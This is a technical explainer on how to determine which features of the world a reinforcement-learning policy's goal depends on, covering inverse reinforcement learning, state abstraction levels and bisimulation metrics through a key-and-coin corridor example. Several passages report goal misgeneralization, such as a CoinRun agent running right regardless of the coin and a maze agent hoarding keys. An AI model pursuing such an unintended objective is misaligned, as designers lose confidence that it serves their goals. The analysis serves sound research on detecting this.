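# Which features of the world a learned policy's goal depends on

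## What it means for a policy's goal to depend on a feature

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, through reward. The agent observes its surroundings, takes an action, receives a number as its reward and observes again. Over many rounds, a training algorithm adjusts the agent so that it collects more reward. The result is a policy, a rule that maps what the agent observes to what it does. Today this rule is usually a neural network. A network that has learned to act well in a complicated environment will usually hold a lot of information about it, but its actions depend on only some of that information. The agent's goal, if it has one, may depend on even less.

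Watching an agent at its usual task often fails to show which features of the world its goal depends on, because agents with different goals can behave identically as long as the task stays the same. Part of the difficulty is conceptual, since "depends on" can mean several things, and it is easy to mistake evidence of one kind of dependence for evidence of another.

### States, rewards and values

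The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, and a reward function R, which in the simplest version assigns a number to each state. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) separates the reward function from everything else, which it calls the "environment". This makes it possible to describe the same agent, with the same reward function, in many environments.

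A discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less, so a reward n steps away counts γⁿ times as much as the same reward now. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that is ten steps away is worth 10 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 3.5. The value of a state under a policy is the total discounted reward the agent can expect from that state onwards if it follows the policy. An optimal policy makes this value as high as possible in every state. A state with no reward of its own can still have a high value because a reward lies a few steps beyond it.

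### Two agents in a corridor

In a simple example, an agent starts in a corridor with a key two steps behind it and a locked door ahead. One coin lies beyond the door, at the far end of the corridor, six steps from the start. The agent picks up the coin on reaching it, which ends the episode. The coin is either gold, worth 10, or silver, worth 1, and the wallpaper is either red or blue. Both the metal and the wallpaper color are chosen at random before the agent's first move. The designers reward the agent only with the coin's worth.

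Training could produce a coin agent, whose goal is to get valuable coins, or an end agent, whose goal is only to reach the end of the corridor and which would go there even if the coin were missing. Here, an agent's goal is a reward function whose maximisation accounts for what the agent does. Both agents turn back for the key, open the door and walk to the end by the shortest way, whatever the coin and wallpaper are like. They earn the same reward, so the training score doesn't favour either.

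*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes the intended objective, which is the reward the designers trained the agent on, from the behavioural objective, which is the reward the trained agent appears to pursue. The two coincide for an agent that pursues the coin but differ for one that pursues the end of the level, and nobody will notice the difference until someone moves the coin. Something like this happened in the video game CoinRun, where an agent trained with the coin always at the right-hand end kept running right when the coin was elsewhere. The intended objective may also be a poor statement of what the designers hoped for, but that is a separate problem, because a policy can end up with the wrong behavioural objective even when the reward function is faultless.

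Langosco and colleagues use Bayes' rule to make "appears to pursue" precise. They start with a prior probability for each candidate reward function, and with the probability that an agent pursuing it would produce any given trajectory (a sequence of states and actions). After watching the agent, they give each candidate a probability proportional to its prior times the probability of the observed trajectory under that candidate. They also consider the hypothesis that the policy is a "device" with no goal, and attribute a goal only if the agent hypothesis accounts for the trajectories better. In a gridworld small enough for exact calculation, a policy that kept walking to where its goal used to be had a 0.9999 probability of being an agent, while a policy that got stuck when it began from a new square had a probability of 0.07. The method does not scale, because a sensible prior over objectives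 is hard to write down and the sums quickly become intractable.

If both agents act optimally, both reward functions assign the same probability to every observed walk in the corridor. The odds between the two reward functions therefore stay at their prior value, however many episodes we observe.

The agent's mistakes might also be weak evidence of its goal. In the maximum-entropy model, a popular choice for the trajectory probabilities, a trajectory's probability grows exponentially with its reward. If gold brought more reward than silver, the model would predict that the coin agent makes mistakes less often on its way to gold. But a network could also become more reliable in gold corridors because errors there lost more reward during training, whatever goal it learned.

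### Encoding, response, means and goal

An agent can relate to a feature of its surroundings in at least four ways, and the corridor has an example of each.

A feature is encoded if someone with access to the network could recover it from the network's internal activity. Wallpaper covers most of what the agent sees, so the encoder (the part of the network that turns an observation into an internal representation) may well encode its colour. Even so, the colour need not affect the policy's behaviour or goal. The wallpaper is a distractor, meaning that it affects neither the reward nor anything that leads to reward.

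An agent's actions respond to a feature if changing only that feature would change what the agent does in some state. Both agents respond to whether they hold the key, since they head for the door with it and turn back without it. But an agent's actions can also respond to a feature that its goal does not depend on. Suppose the corridor is two squares wide, and the policy keeps to the left when the wallpaper is red and to the right when it is blue. The actions respond to the wallpaper, but the agent gains and loses nothing by this because the two routes are equally long. When actions are equally good, training does not favor any of them, but the network still has to output one.

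A feature can matter as a means, because it changes which outcomes the agent can reach, or how soon. An agent that starts with the key can reach the coin in six steps. Without it, the agent needs ten, because it must first walk two steps back for the key and two forward again. The starting state in a gold corridor is therefore worth 10 × 0.9⁶, about 5.3, to the coin agent if it has the key and about 3.5 if it doesn't. If there is no key anywhere, the state is worth nothing. The end agent's values shift in the same proportion. So the key is relevant to both agents, but only instrumentally.

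Finally, the goal itself can depend on the feature. The coin agent's goal depends on the coin's metal and the end agent's does not, although the metal changes neither agent's actions in the corridor. Wallpaper, by contrast, can affect behaviour without being part of any goal. The four relations therefore can't be ordered so that each includes the ones before it. However, an agent whose goal depends on the metal must be able to tell gold from silver when the difference matters, so its network must encode that difference in some form. Finding the metal encoded is still poor evidence that the agent is the coin agent rather than the end agent, because a network that also learns to predict value must encode the metal to predict future rewards that differ tenfold.

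### Defining goal relevance by choice

A feature is goal-relevant for an agent if there are two outcomes that differ only in that feature and the agent is not indifferent between them.

"Outcome" here means a finished course of events, with nothing left for the agent to do. Without that restriction, the key would pass the test, since either agent would rather start with it than without it. But if two finished episodes are equally long and the coin has been collected in both, neither agent prefers the one where it still holds the key to the one where the key has vanished, because it has no further use for the key.

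In real networks, it can be hard to tell whether a feature is part of the goal or only a means to it. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in mazes that held keys and chests, where each chest used up a key and only opening a chest brought reward. During training there were twice as many chests as keys. They then tested the agent with twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys had no chest to open. The agent routinely went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest, which delayed its reward. Occasionally it spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the keys displayed in its own inventory in the corner of the screen. The researchers describe its objective as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. On this reading, which is the natural one, the agent's goal now depends on keys. But an agent that wanted only to open chests, and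 acted as though keys were still scarce, would also collect too many. The detours therefore show that the agent either values keys for themselves or misjudges how many it needs.

The definition has a precedent outside machine learning. Conjoint measurement, which economists and psychologists developed in the early 1960s, is the theory of how to derive numerical scales from choices between objects with several attributes, such as offices that differ in rent, size and commuting time. Krantz, Luce, Suppes and Tversky gave it its classic treatment in *Foundations of Measurement* (1971), and one of their conditions is that attributes be "essential". Bouyssou and Pirlot define this condition in *Conjoint Measurement Tools for MCDM*. If (x, a) is an object with level x of one attribute and levels a of all the others, that attribute is essential when (x, a) is strictly preferred to (y, a) for some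 x, y and a. Measurement theorists assume that attributes are essential. Gonzales, for example, does so in *Additive Utility Without Solvability on All Components* to avoid trivial cases, in which an attribute has no effect on preferences. With a learned policy, the aim is to find out whether a feature is essential.

The words "some a" matter because a feature may affect the policy's preferences only under some combinations of the other features. The coin agent prefers gold to silver when it gets the coin, but when the door never opens, it is indifferent to what lay behind it. A tester who compared only outcomes in which the door stays shut would wrongly conclude that the metal is irrelevant. Bouyssou and Pirlot mention diners who prefer red wine with beef and white with fish. Averaged over main courses, such a diner may show no preference between the wines, yet the wine is essential. One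 clear preference is enough to show that a feature is goal-relevant, but showing that it is irrelevant requires trying every combination of the other features or having some reason to think that they do not interact.

Goal relevance is also binary, so it does not measure how much a feature counts. Bouyssou and Pirlot warn that asking whether one attribute is "more important" than another makes no sense in the additive model that most of their theory concerns. One can instead ask how much of one thing the chooser would give up for a stated change in another. With γ = 0.9, the coin agent would walk up to 21 extra steps to get gold instead of silver, since 10 × 0.9²¹ is just above 1 and 10 × 0.9²² is just below it.

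### Choices that never arise in training

No action in the corridor affects the metal. For the coin agent, a gold corridor and a silver one are the same environment, except that all rewards in one are ten times those in the other. Amin and Singh prove that multiplying a reward function by a positive constant, or adding the same constant to every state's reward, leaves the optimal policies unchanged in every environment, so the metal makes no difference to what the coin agent does. Its preference can only show in an environment where it can choose between gold and silver, such as a fork with a different coin at the end of each branch.

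The general problem is familiar from inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer an agent's reward function from its behaviour. Amin and Singh give the example of an agent that always takes the shortest path to a square x in a maze. It may be that only x is rewarding, or that another square, y, is also rewarding but less so, and the agent passes through y whenever it lies on a shortest path to x. Only observing the agent in a maze with different walls, where x is far away and y is near, can show which explanation is right. They also ran simulations on grids of a hundred squares, with one square worth 10 and five worth 1. Even the best of their many reward estimates from a single maze was off by more than 5 on at least one square.

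An experimenter with full control over the environment can do far better. The experimenter first puts the agent in one of two states and lets it stay or move to the other. The agent's choice shows that the chosen state's reward is at least as high as the other's, and rounds of such comparisons find the best and worst states. The experimenter then offers the agent a choice between each remaining state and a gamble between those two, adjusting the odds until the agent is about to switch. This recovers the whole reward function to any desired accuracy, up to scale and an added constant, and the number of experiments grows only with the logarithm of the number of states. Changing the scale or adding a constant doesn't alter which of two outcomes has the higher reward, so the procedure can determine goal relevance.

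"At least as high" is weaker than it may look. If the branches of the fork are equally long, the end agent could take the gold one every time, out of the same sort of habit that kept it to the left of red wallpaper. To show a preference, the agent has to give something up for it. If the gold branch is ten steps longer, the coin agent still takes it, while the end agent takes the short one. An agent indifferent to all outcomes might also take the long branch, since every action is optimal for it, and no experiment can exclude that. Amin and Singh set this case aside, which seems reasonable for an agent that reliably goes back for a key.

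Their result also assumes that the agent behaves optimally in every environment the experimenter builds, which is much harder to grant for a neural network. Training shaped the network's behaviour in corridors with one coin. At a fork, it may dither, or its choice between gold and silver may vary with the lighting. If its choices across many environments contradict one another, the only reward function that fits them all may be a constant one, on which no feature is goal-relevant. The same network might still choose consistently within a narrower range of environments, and differently within another. So a claim that a policy's goal depends on the coin's metal should state the range of environments it covers. That range has to be wider than the training environment, because otherwise the end agent would satisfy the claim too, and narrow enough for the agent to remain competent throughout.

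## Five ways to group states, and what each counts as relevant

A state abstraction assigns every state to a group and treats all members of a group as the same. For example, an agent that treated a red corridor and a blue one as the same state would lose nothing. A grouping ignores a feature if states that differ only in that feature are always in the same group. So one might look for the features that matter to an agent by finding the coarsest grouping that is still good enough, then checking which features it doesn't ignore. The answer depends heavily on what "good enough" means.

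*Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs* (Li, Walsh and Littman, 2006) sorted the many criteria researchers had already proposed for grouping the states of a Markov decision process (MDP) into five types. The types run from finest to coarsest, where one grouping is finer than another if it only divides the other's groups further. *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs* (Walsh, Li and Littman) lists what planning and learning algorithms can achieve with each type.

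### What grouped states must share

Most of the criteria use action values. The action value Qπ(s, a) is the expected total discounted reward if an agent takes action a in state s and then follows policy π. Q*(s, a) is the same quantity when the agent behaves optimally after that action. An optimal action in s is one with the highest Q*. The reward, R(s, a), may now depend on the action as well as the state.

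The strictest criterion, the model level, preserves the one-step model of the environment. Two states s and t may share a group only if, for every action a,

R(s, a) = R(t, a), and

the probability of moving from s into group C under a equals the probability of moving from t into C under a, for every group C.

Rosas (2026), in *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion*, defines a bisimulation the same way. The wallpaper can drop out because the definition of the groups refers to the groups themselves. A red corridor leads only to red states and a blue one only to blue states, but the red and blue states belong to the same groups, so the probabilities of reaching each group match. *Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs* (2020) gives a similar example, in which a bisimulation depends on where the dishes in a room are and how dirty they are, whatever the wallpaper. That paper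 equates the model level with bisimulation, as most of the literature does. *On the relation of bisimulation, model irrelevance, and corresponding regret bounds* disputes this and treats bisimulation as the coarser of the two, but under the definition above they coincide.

At the all-policies level, grouped states need only have equal action values, so Qπ(s, a) = Qπ(t, a) for every action and every policy. This requirement is looser because equal totals can come from different rewards at different times. The optimal-values level requires equality only for Q*, so it ignores how well bad policies would do. At the action-and-value level, grouped states must share an optimal action and its value, but their other actions may have different values. At the action-only level, they need only share an optimal action.

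The ordering of the five levels holds if "every policy" in the all-policies level means every policy that acts alike in grouped states. It can fail if other policies are included. Suppose a policy walks forward when the wallpaper is red and stands still when it is blue. Red and blue corridors then have different action values under that policy, although the model level merges them. *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning* (2025) uses a counterexample of this type to show that equal models do not guarantee equal action values for policies that react to irrelevant features.

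Putting every state in its own group satisfies all five criteria, so the relevant differences between states under each criterion are those that remain in the coarsest grouping it allows. The action-only criterion may allow several coarsest groupings, because a state with two equally good actions can join either of two groups.

### Planning and learning on groups

Planning with a grouping starts with a smaller decision process whose states are the groups. Its rewards and transition probabilities are weighted averages over the members of each group. An algorithm solves this smaller process, and the agent then takes the action chosen for each original state's group.

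Q-learning, a standard learning algorithm, needs no model. It keeps an estimate of every action's value and, after each step, moves the estimate for the action just taken towards the reward received plus γ times the best estimate in the next state. With a grouping, it keeps one estimate per group and action. Walsh and colleagues give these guarantees, with proofs in the earlier paper by the same three authors:

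| Level | Planning on the groups | Q-learning on the groups |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Optimal | Converges to an optimal policy |
| All policies | Optimal | Converges to an optimal policy |
| Optimal values | Optimal | Converges to an optimal policy |
| Action and value | Optimal | May not converge, but the action it rates highest is optimal |
| Action only | Can be suboptimal | Can converge to a suboptimal policy |

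Engineers use these results to justify new designs. *Learning Manipulation Skills Via Hierarchical Spatial Attention* (2019), for instance, shows that its simplified description of a robot's task preserves optimal action values, so Q-learning on that description still finds an optimal policy.

At the action-and-value level, Q-learning may keep changing its estimates for bad actions. A bad action can be worse in some grouped states than in others, so its estimate depends on which of those states the learner has visited lately, which in turn depends on its other estimates. If the learner follows a fixed policy while it gathers experience, the estimates settle. Either way, they do no harm, because a bad action is worse than the shared optimal action in every state in the group, and so also on average.

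The action-only level has no such protection, because it can merge a state where a lot of reward is available with one where little is. Jong and Stone (2005), in *State Abstraction Discovery from Irrelevant State Variables*, show what can go wrong in a world of four states. Two variables, X and Y, each take the value 0 or 1, and there are two actions, solid and dashed. When X = 0, solid gives no reward and leads to a state with X = 1 where either action gives a reward of 3. Dashed gives a reward of 1 and leads to the other state with X = 1, where solid gives 0 and dashed gives 1. The episode ends after the second action. The best total is 3, which the agent gets by taking solid and then either action. One optimal policy is to take solid when X = 0 and dashed when X = 1, regardless of Y.

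If the states that differ only in Y are merged, both actions at X = 0 lead to the same group. Whatever value v a learner gives that group, it compares 0 + v for solid with 1 + v for dashed, so it chooses dashed and gets 2 instead of 3. The grouping can still express an optimal policy, but it lacks the information needed to find one. To address this, Jong and Stone use such a grouping only inside an "option", a packaged course of action that the learner can decline where it works badly.

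### A variable that optimal behaviour never reveals

Walsh and colleagues built a small grid world in which the levels group states differently. A state consists of the agent's coordinates X and Y, a Color and a Counter. Color and Counter take integer values from 0 to d − 1. Anywhere in the grid, the agent can raise the Counter by one for a reward of −1, or raise the Color by one for a reward of −Color − 1. Raising either variable from d − 1 returns it to 0.

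The paper's algorithm solves some example worlds, groups the states and works out which variables the grouping needs. A variable is irrelevant if ignoring it merges only states that the grouping merges anyway. The paper mistakenly gives this test as the definition of "relevant", but its results fit only the reading used here. The optimal-values level needs Color, Y and X, the action-and-value level needs Y and X, and the action-only level needs only X. The Counter is irrelevant at all three levels because raising it has the same cost at every value and changes nothing else that matters.

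Suppose two states are on the same square, but Color is 0 in one and 4 in the other. Raising Color carries a penalty of 1 in one state and 5 in the other, so the action's value differs and the optimal-values level separates the states. An optimal agent never raises Color, because doing so always brings a penalty and never helps. Neither the best action nor its value depends on Color, so the coarser levels drop it. The action-only level also drops Y, which affects how much reward the agent can still earn but not what it should do next. A planner that uses X alone then finds a suboptimal policy.

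Nobody could learn that Color affects an optimal agent's reward by watching the agent in this world. Color is still goal-relevant to an agent that pursues this reward. If two finished episodes each include one raise of the Color and are otherwise identical, the agent prefers the one where the Color was at 0 to the one where it was at 4. As with the coin's metal, only a different environment could reveal that preference.

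### The corridor at each level

In the corridor, a state consists of the agent's position, whether it holds the key, the coin's metal and the wallpaper. Under the designers' reward, all five levels drop the wallpaper, and the four finer ones keep everything else. If the coin is n steps away by the shortest route, including any detour for the key, the optimal value is 10 × 0.9ⁿ for gold and 0.9ⁿ for silver. n is at most 8 with the key and at least 9 without it, and the corridor is too short for distant gold to be worth as little as nearby silver. So the optimal value alone determines the position, the key and the metal, and even the action-and-value level cannot merge states that differ in any of them. *Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the same point about a chain of states with a reward at one position, where grouping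 by action values generally cannot merge different positions.

The action-only level keeps just one feature, whether the agent holds the key. The agent should go forward if it has the key and back if it doesn't, wherever it stands and whatever the coin is made of. This grouping is wrong for identifying the coin agent's goal, because it keeps the key, which matters to the agent only as a means, and drops the coin's metal, which the goal depends on.

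These groupings depend on a reward function and an environment, and need not describe the agent. If we compute them from the end agent's reward instead, the four finer levels drop the metal as well as the wallpaper. *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation* (2026) acknowledges that information its method discards for one task may be essential to another, so the method must learn a new representation whenever the reward changes. The difficulty is more basic when we are unsure of a trained agent's goal, because we would need to know the goal before we could compute its grouping.

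The action-only level is a poor test of a trained agent's goal, although it seems the easiest level to apply because actions are visible. Jong and Stone tried to detect it from the results of learning, and three of their findings show why it is a poor test.

In Jong and Stone's four-state world, Y is irrelevant to optimal action. But after one run of Q-learning, the learner rated one of two equally good actions at 3.00 and the other at 2.60, and its preferred action when X = 1 varied with Y. Because that run alone would have suggested that Y mattered, they ran the algorithm 25 times and tested whether a single action could be best for both values of Y. The test did not reject this hypothesis (p-values of 0.367 and 0.731), whereas the same test for X gave p-values of 0.001 or less. This method identifies which variables the task requires, but an individual learned policy may still respond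 to variables the task doesn't require.

Relevance can also change within an episode. In a simulated taxi task with 500 states, the taxi must fetch a passenger and drive to one of four destinations. The final reward depends on the destination from the outset, but the best action doesn't depend on it until the passenger is aboard. When the passenger was waiting in the upper left corner, the test correctly found the destination irrelevant on every square. With the passenger aboard, the destination was relevant on all but four squares, where driving north was a good action whatever the destination.

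The last problem is duplicated features. Suppose a screen shows a key icon exactly when the agent holds the key. The agent needs to see either the icon or the key, but not both, so a test that removes one feature at a time wrongly finds both irrelevant. Jong and Stone therefore test sets of variables as well as single ones. The same mistake can occur in any search for goal-relevant features when two features always appeared together in training.

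### Grouping by reward alone

Since an agent's goal here is a reward function, we could also group states only by immediate reward. The coin agent's reward gives three groups: states where the agent has just reached a gold coin, states where it has just reached a silver coin, and all other states. This grouping distinguishes gold from silver and ignores the wallpaper and the key. It comes closer to the coin agent's goal than any of the five levels does.

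Grouping by reward is coarser than bisimulation, because bisimilar states have equal rewards by definition. Bisimulation also separates states by how they lead to reward, and these distinctions can be added step by step. *Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes* (Dean and Givan, 1997) gives an algorithm that takes any initial grouping and finds the coarsest way to subdivide it so that, for each action, states in the same group have equal chances of moving into every other group. If we start from the three reward groups in the corridor, the squares next to a coin split off first, because one step forward from them leads to a reward. The squares two steps away split off next, and so on backwards. The starting state with the key separates in the sixth round and the one without it in the tenth. Position and key affect the grouping only because of where they lead, and the wallpaper never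 causes a split.

One might expect the reward-only grouping to be coarser than the other levels too, but it isn't. A two-state example proves this. In state A the agent collects a silver coin, worth 1, and moves to state B. There it collects a gold coin, worth 10, and the episode ends. Only one action is available in each state, and it is the same one. With γ = 0.9, the value of A is

1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10,

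which is also the value of B. With only one action there is only one policy, so the two states have the same action values under every policy and the same optimal action. All four levels coarser than bisimulation therefore allow A and B to share a group, while the immediate rewards, 1 and 10, keep them apart.

Conversely, the agent gets no reward in the corridor's starting state whether or not it holds the key, so the reward-only grouping merges the two cases. Their optimal actions differ, so even the action-only level separates them, and every finer level must too. So neither kind of grouping is always finer than the other.

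The example also shows that an abstraction can be good for planning and still omit part of the goal. A planner that merges A and B calculates the correct value, 10, however it weights them. But the coin agent would rather finish an episode with gold than with silver, and the merged state doesn't record which coin is in front of the agent.

Calling a feature "relevant" therefore means little without saying which level is in use. In the grid world, color is relevant to the optimal action values but not to the optimal action. *Temporally Abstract Bisimulation in Learned World Models* (2026) describes a criterion outside the five levels, value equivalence, which requires a learned model's one-step value calculations to be correct only for a chosen set of policies and value functions. None of the five levels provides the list of goal-relevant features. The finer ones include means along with ends,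 and all except bisimulation can omit a feature that the reward distinguishes. The reward-only grouping avoids both faults, but constructing it requires already knowing the agent's reward function.

### Near matches

Exact equality is often too much to ask. Le Lan, Bellemare and Castro (2021), in *Metrics and continuity in reinforcement learning*, generated 100 random decision processes with 200 states each and found that exact bisimulation left most states in groups of their own. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2016), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, therefore replace equality with similarity. In their version of the optimal-values level, two states may share a group if, for every action, their optimal action values differ by at most ε. With rewards scaled to lie between 0 and 1, they prove that an agent that plans on the groups loses at most

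2ε / (1 − γ)²

of value, whatever state it starts from.

In the proof of the bound, an error of up to ε can enter at each time step, and with discounting these errors add up to at most ε/(1 − γ) in any action's estimated value. The action that looks best on the groups can therefore be worse than the truly best one by up to twice that amount, if its value is overestimated and the best action's value is underestimated. The agent might make this mistake at every step, which multiplies the possible loss by another 1/(1 − γ).

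With γ = 0.9, the bound is 200ε. No policy can get a total reward above 1/(1 − γ) = 10, so the bound is uninformative once ε reaches 0.05. The actual loss depends on the task. In a taxi task with γ = 0.95, Abel and colleagues could reduce the number of states without hurting performance when ε was between 0.02 and 0.025, but performance fell sharply at larger values. They attribute this to the task having a single goal, because the agent gets no reward once the grouping loses information needed to reach it. In a random process with 100 states, performance declined smoothly because many policies were nearly optimal.

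A tolerance makes it even harder to infer a goal from a grouping. If we divide the coin rewards by ten to fit the scale, gold is worth 1 and silver 0.1. In a much longer corridor, with ε = 0.01, gold and silver states may share a group once the coin is 43 or more steps away, because discounting shrinks the difference between them below the tolerance. The agent's preference for getting gold over silver is just as strong, since gold is still worth ten times as much. The groups may also depend on the order in which the algorithm considers the states, because one state can be within ε of two others that are not within ε of each other. Abel and colleagues randomised the order between trials for this reason. Bisimulation metrics avoid the arbitrary cut-off by giving each pair of states a distance.

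### Matching actions as well as states

All these groupings compare the same action in both states. Mirroring the corridor puts the coin at the left-hand end and the key to the right of the start, but changes nothing that matters to the coin agent. If the actions are "left" and "right", bisimulation still puts the two corridors in different groups, because moving right takes the agent towards the coin in one and away from it in the other.

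An MDP homomorphism can merge the two corridors. Ravindran (2004) built a framework for abstraction on this idea in *An Algebraic Approach to Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*. A homomorphism maps each state to an abstract state and each action to an abstract action, and the action mapping may depend on the state. State-action pairs that map to the same abstract pair must give the same reward and have the same probability of leading to each abstract state. Here the abstract action "towards the coin" stands for "right" in the original corridor and "left" in its mirror image. Rosas gives the example of walking, where "advance the free leg" moves the right leg when the left one is planted and the left leg when the right one is planted. If every action must keep its own label, a homomorphism reduces to a bisimulation.

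Lax bisimulation similarly relaxes the comparison by requiring that, for every action in one state, some action in the other has the same reward and the same chances of reaching each group. Le Lan and colleagues tested a graded version on their random processes. It gave smaller errors than ordinary bisimulation when they estimated the optimal value of unfamiliar states from the most similar known state. It failed when they estimated the values of particular actions. This is to be expected because two states can match overall while the same action has different effects in each.

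Matching actions can make left and right irrelevant, but again only relative to a reward function. Suppose training had instead produced an agent whose goal was to reach the right-hand end. In the original corridor, that end is beyond the locked door, ten steps from the start by way of the key. In the mirror image, it is the square with the key, two steps from the start. No relabelling of actions makes the two starting states equivalent for this agent, so a homomorphism computed from its reward would not group them together.

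## How bisimulation metrics measure whether a difference between states matters

Bisimulation puts two states in the same group only if every action gives the same reward in both and has the same chance of leading to each group. This condition is all-or-nothing, so a tiny change can determine whether two states meet it. *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes* (Ferns, Panangaden and Precup, 2012; first presented in 2004) takes the definition from Givan, Dean and Greig (2003) and shows the problem with four states and a single action. If no state gives a reward, all four share a group. If one state, v, gives even a tiny reward, it forms its own group. Two of the others, s and t, can then share a group only if they have exactly the same probability of moving to v. Researchers usually estimate such probabilities from data, and two estimates almost never match exactly.

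Ferns and colleagues therefore replaced the yes-or-no condition with a distance:

d(s, t) = max over actions a of [ |R(s, a) − R(t, a)| + γ W(P(s, a), P(t, a)) ]

P(s, a) is the probability distribution over next states after action a in state s. W is the Wasserstein distance between two such distributions, which uses the metric d itself as the distance between individual states. Two states are close under d if every action earns similar rewards in both and leads to similar next states. d is 0 exactly when the two states are bisimilar.

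Ferns and colleagues' version multiplies the reward difference by a weight, typically 1 − γ, which keeps every distance at or below 1 when rewards lie between 0 and 1. *Scalable methods for computing state similarity in deterministic Markov Decision Processes* (Castro, 2019) leaves the weight out, so distances have the same units as the reward, which makes the corridor example easier to follow.

### The corridor in numbers

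The definition is circular because d appears on both sides. We can solve it by setting every distance to 0, using the right-hand side to compute better distances, and repeating that step. In the corridor, each action has one certain result, and Castro shows that W is then the distance between the two next states.

Under the designers' reward and with γ = 0.9, the distance between two states that differ only in the coin's metal is calculated in rounds. The first round counts only differences in immediate reward, so the gold and silver states at the coin are 10 − 1 = 9 apart and all other such pairs are still at 0. In the second round, the states one step before the coin are 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 apart, and in the third, the states two steps before it are about 7.3 apart. The seventh round reaches the starting state with the key, six steps from the coin, where gold and silver are 9 × 0.9⁶, or about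 4.8, apart. Without the key, the coin is ten steps away and the distance is about 3.1.

If two states differ only in wallpaper, every round of the calculation gives a distance of 0, because their rewards are the same and taking the same action in both leads to two states that again differ only in wallpaper.

When γ is below 1, each round of this procedure shrinks the largest remaining error to at most γ times its previous size. The Banach fixed-point theorem then guarantees that the distances converge to the same values whatever the starting guess. In the weighted version with γ = 0.9, 44 rounds are enough to bring every distance within 0.01 of its final value.

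Zurek, Chen and Hanna (2026), in *Game-Theoretic Foundations for Undiscounted Bisimulation Metrics*, describe the same calculation as a game played on a pair of states. A challenger picks an action that should expose a difference and scores the gap between the two rewards. A matcher then pairs up the possible next states to keep later gaps small, and play continues from the new pair. The distance is the challenger's discounted score when both play optimally. The challenger can never score with a red and a blue corridor, but with a gold and a silver one it walks both copies of the agent to the coin and scores 9 there.

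The game also makes sense without discounting. When γ = 1, infinitely many sets of distances may satisfy the equation, so Zurek and colleagues define the distance as the value of the game instead. Gold and silver are then 9 apart from every square, so the decline from 9 to 4.8 came entirely from discounting. Under this definition, some distances can be infinite, for example when the challenger can keep scoring forever.

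### When the next state is uncertain

Now suppose the metal is chosen at random only when the agent takes its first step. The agent holds the key, and gold appears with probability 0.50 in one corridor and 0.51 in another. Exact bisimulation distinguishes the two starting states, just as it would if one corridor always had gold and the other never did.

The Wasserstein distance W measures how much probability must move, and how far, to turn one distribution into another. Moving probability p from state u to state v adds p × d(u, v), and W is the smallest possible total. After a first step forward, the coin is five steps away, and the gold and silver states are 9 × 0.9⁵, or about 5.3, apart. Changing a 50% chance of gold to 51% moves 0.01 of probability across that distance, so W is about 0.053. After discounting, the starting states are about 0.048 apart, a hundredth of the 4.8 between certain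 gold and certain silver.

Other ways to compare distributions lack this gradual behaviour. Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, and it ignores how similar the states are. *State similarity metrics in reinforcement learning* (Kastner, 2022) compares a process that always ends at the number 1/n with one that always ends at 0. As n grows, the Wasserstein distance between them shrinks towards 0, but the total variation distance stays at 1. Ferns and colleagues tested the total variation version on a grid of 25 squares with γ = 0.9, and loosening the tolerance took them abruptly from merging nothing to merging everything. That version was 100 to 10,000 times faster to compute, though.

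Speed is an obstacle for the Wasserstein version because every round requires solving a separate transport problem for each pair of states and each action. Castro, Kastner and colleagues (2021), in *MICo*, estimate that the running time in practice grows with roughly the fifth power of the number of states, so doubling the number of states makes the calculation take about 32 times as long.

### What a distance implies about value

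Ferns and colleagues proved that the distance limits how much the optimal values of two states can differ. In the unweighted form,

|V*(s) − V*(t)| ≤ d(s, t).

The optimal value of a state is the reward for the best action plus γ times the average value of the next state. For any one action, the rewards in two states differ by no more than the first term of d. W is the smallest average distance that can be achieved by pairing the next states that follow from one state with those that follow from the other. If the values within each pair differ by no more than the distance between its members, the average values differ by no more than W. Ferns and colleagues use this to prove by induction, starting with all values and distances at 0, that the optimal values of two states differ by no more than the distance between them.

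For the metal, the two sides of the bound are equal. The starting state with the key is worth 5.3 in a gold corridor and 0.5 in a silver one, and the difference of 4.8 equals the distance. For the key, the distance is larger than the difference in value, because the definition compares the same actions in both states. In a gold corridor, the start is worth 5.3 with the key and 3.5 without it, a difference of 1.8, but the distance is more than 5.3. Six steps forward bring the agent with the key to the gold coin and leave the agent without it in front of a locked door, which already gives a discounted reward difference of 5.3. The maximum over actions includes walking into the locked door, even though no sensible agent without a key would do so.

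So at the starting state, the key produces a larger distance than the metal, even though the coin agent's goal depends on the metal and the key matters only as a means. Ranking features by bisimulation distance would therefore put them in the wrong order. Setting γ to 0 solves this particular problem because the metric then measures only differences in immediate reward. The metal still produces a distance of 9 at the coin, while the key produces 0 everywhere. With γ at 0, the metric is a graded form of grouping states by reward alone.

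A distance of 0 is easier to interpret than a large one. For the wallpaper, it means that no sequence of actions in the corridor could make the reward depend on the colour. But this holds only for that environment. If there were no key, gold and silver would also be at distance 0 from each other at the start, because the agent could never reach either coin.

Castro calls the original metric pessimistic because it relies on the worst case, and gives a more extreme example than the one with the key. Action a is best in state s, action b is best in state t, and the best action earns a reward of K in each. With γ = 0.9, both states have an optimal value of 10K. The distance between them is also 10K, so it grows without limit as K does, even though their optimal values are always equal. The graded version of lax bisimulation can match action a with action b, so it gives them a distance of 0. It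 still takes every action into account, including ones that no competent policy would take.

### Whose reward goes into the formula

We calculated all these distances with the designers' reward. The end agent's reward is instead 10 for reaching the end of the corridor, whichever coin is there. Both end states, gold and silver, then have a reward of 10, so the distance between them in the first round is 0. The distance between the states one step earlier is 0.9 × 0 = 0, as it is for every earlier pair, so the metal no longer affects the distance anywhere. The wallpaper still has no effect, and the key still produces a distance above 5.3 at the start.

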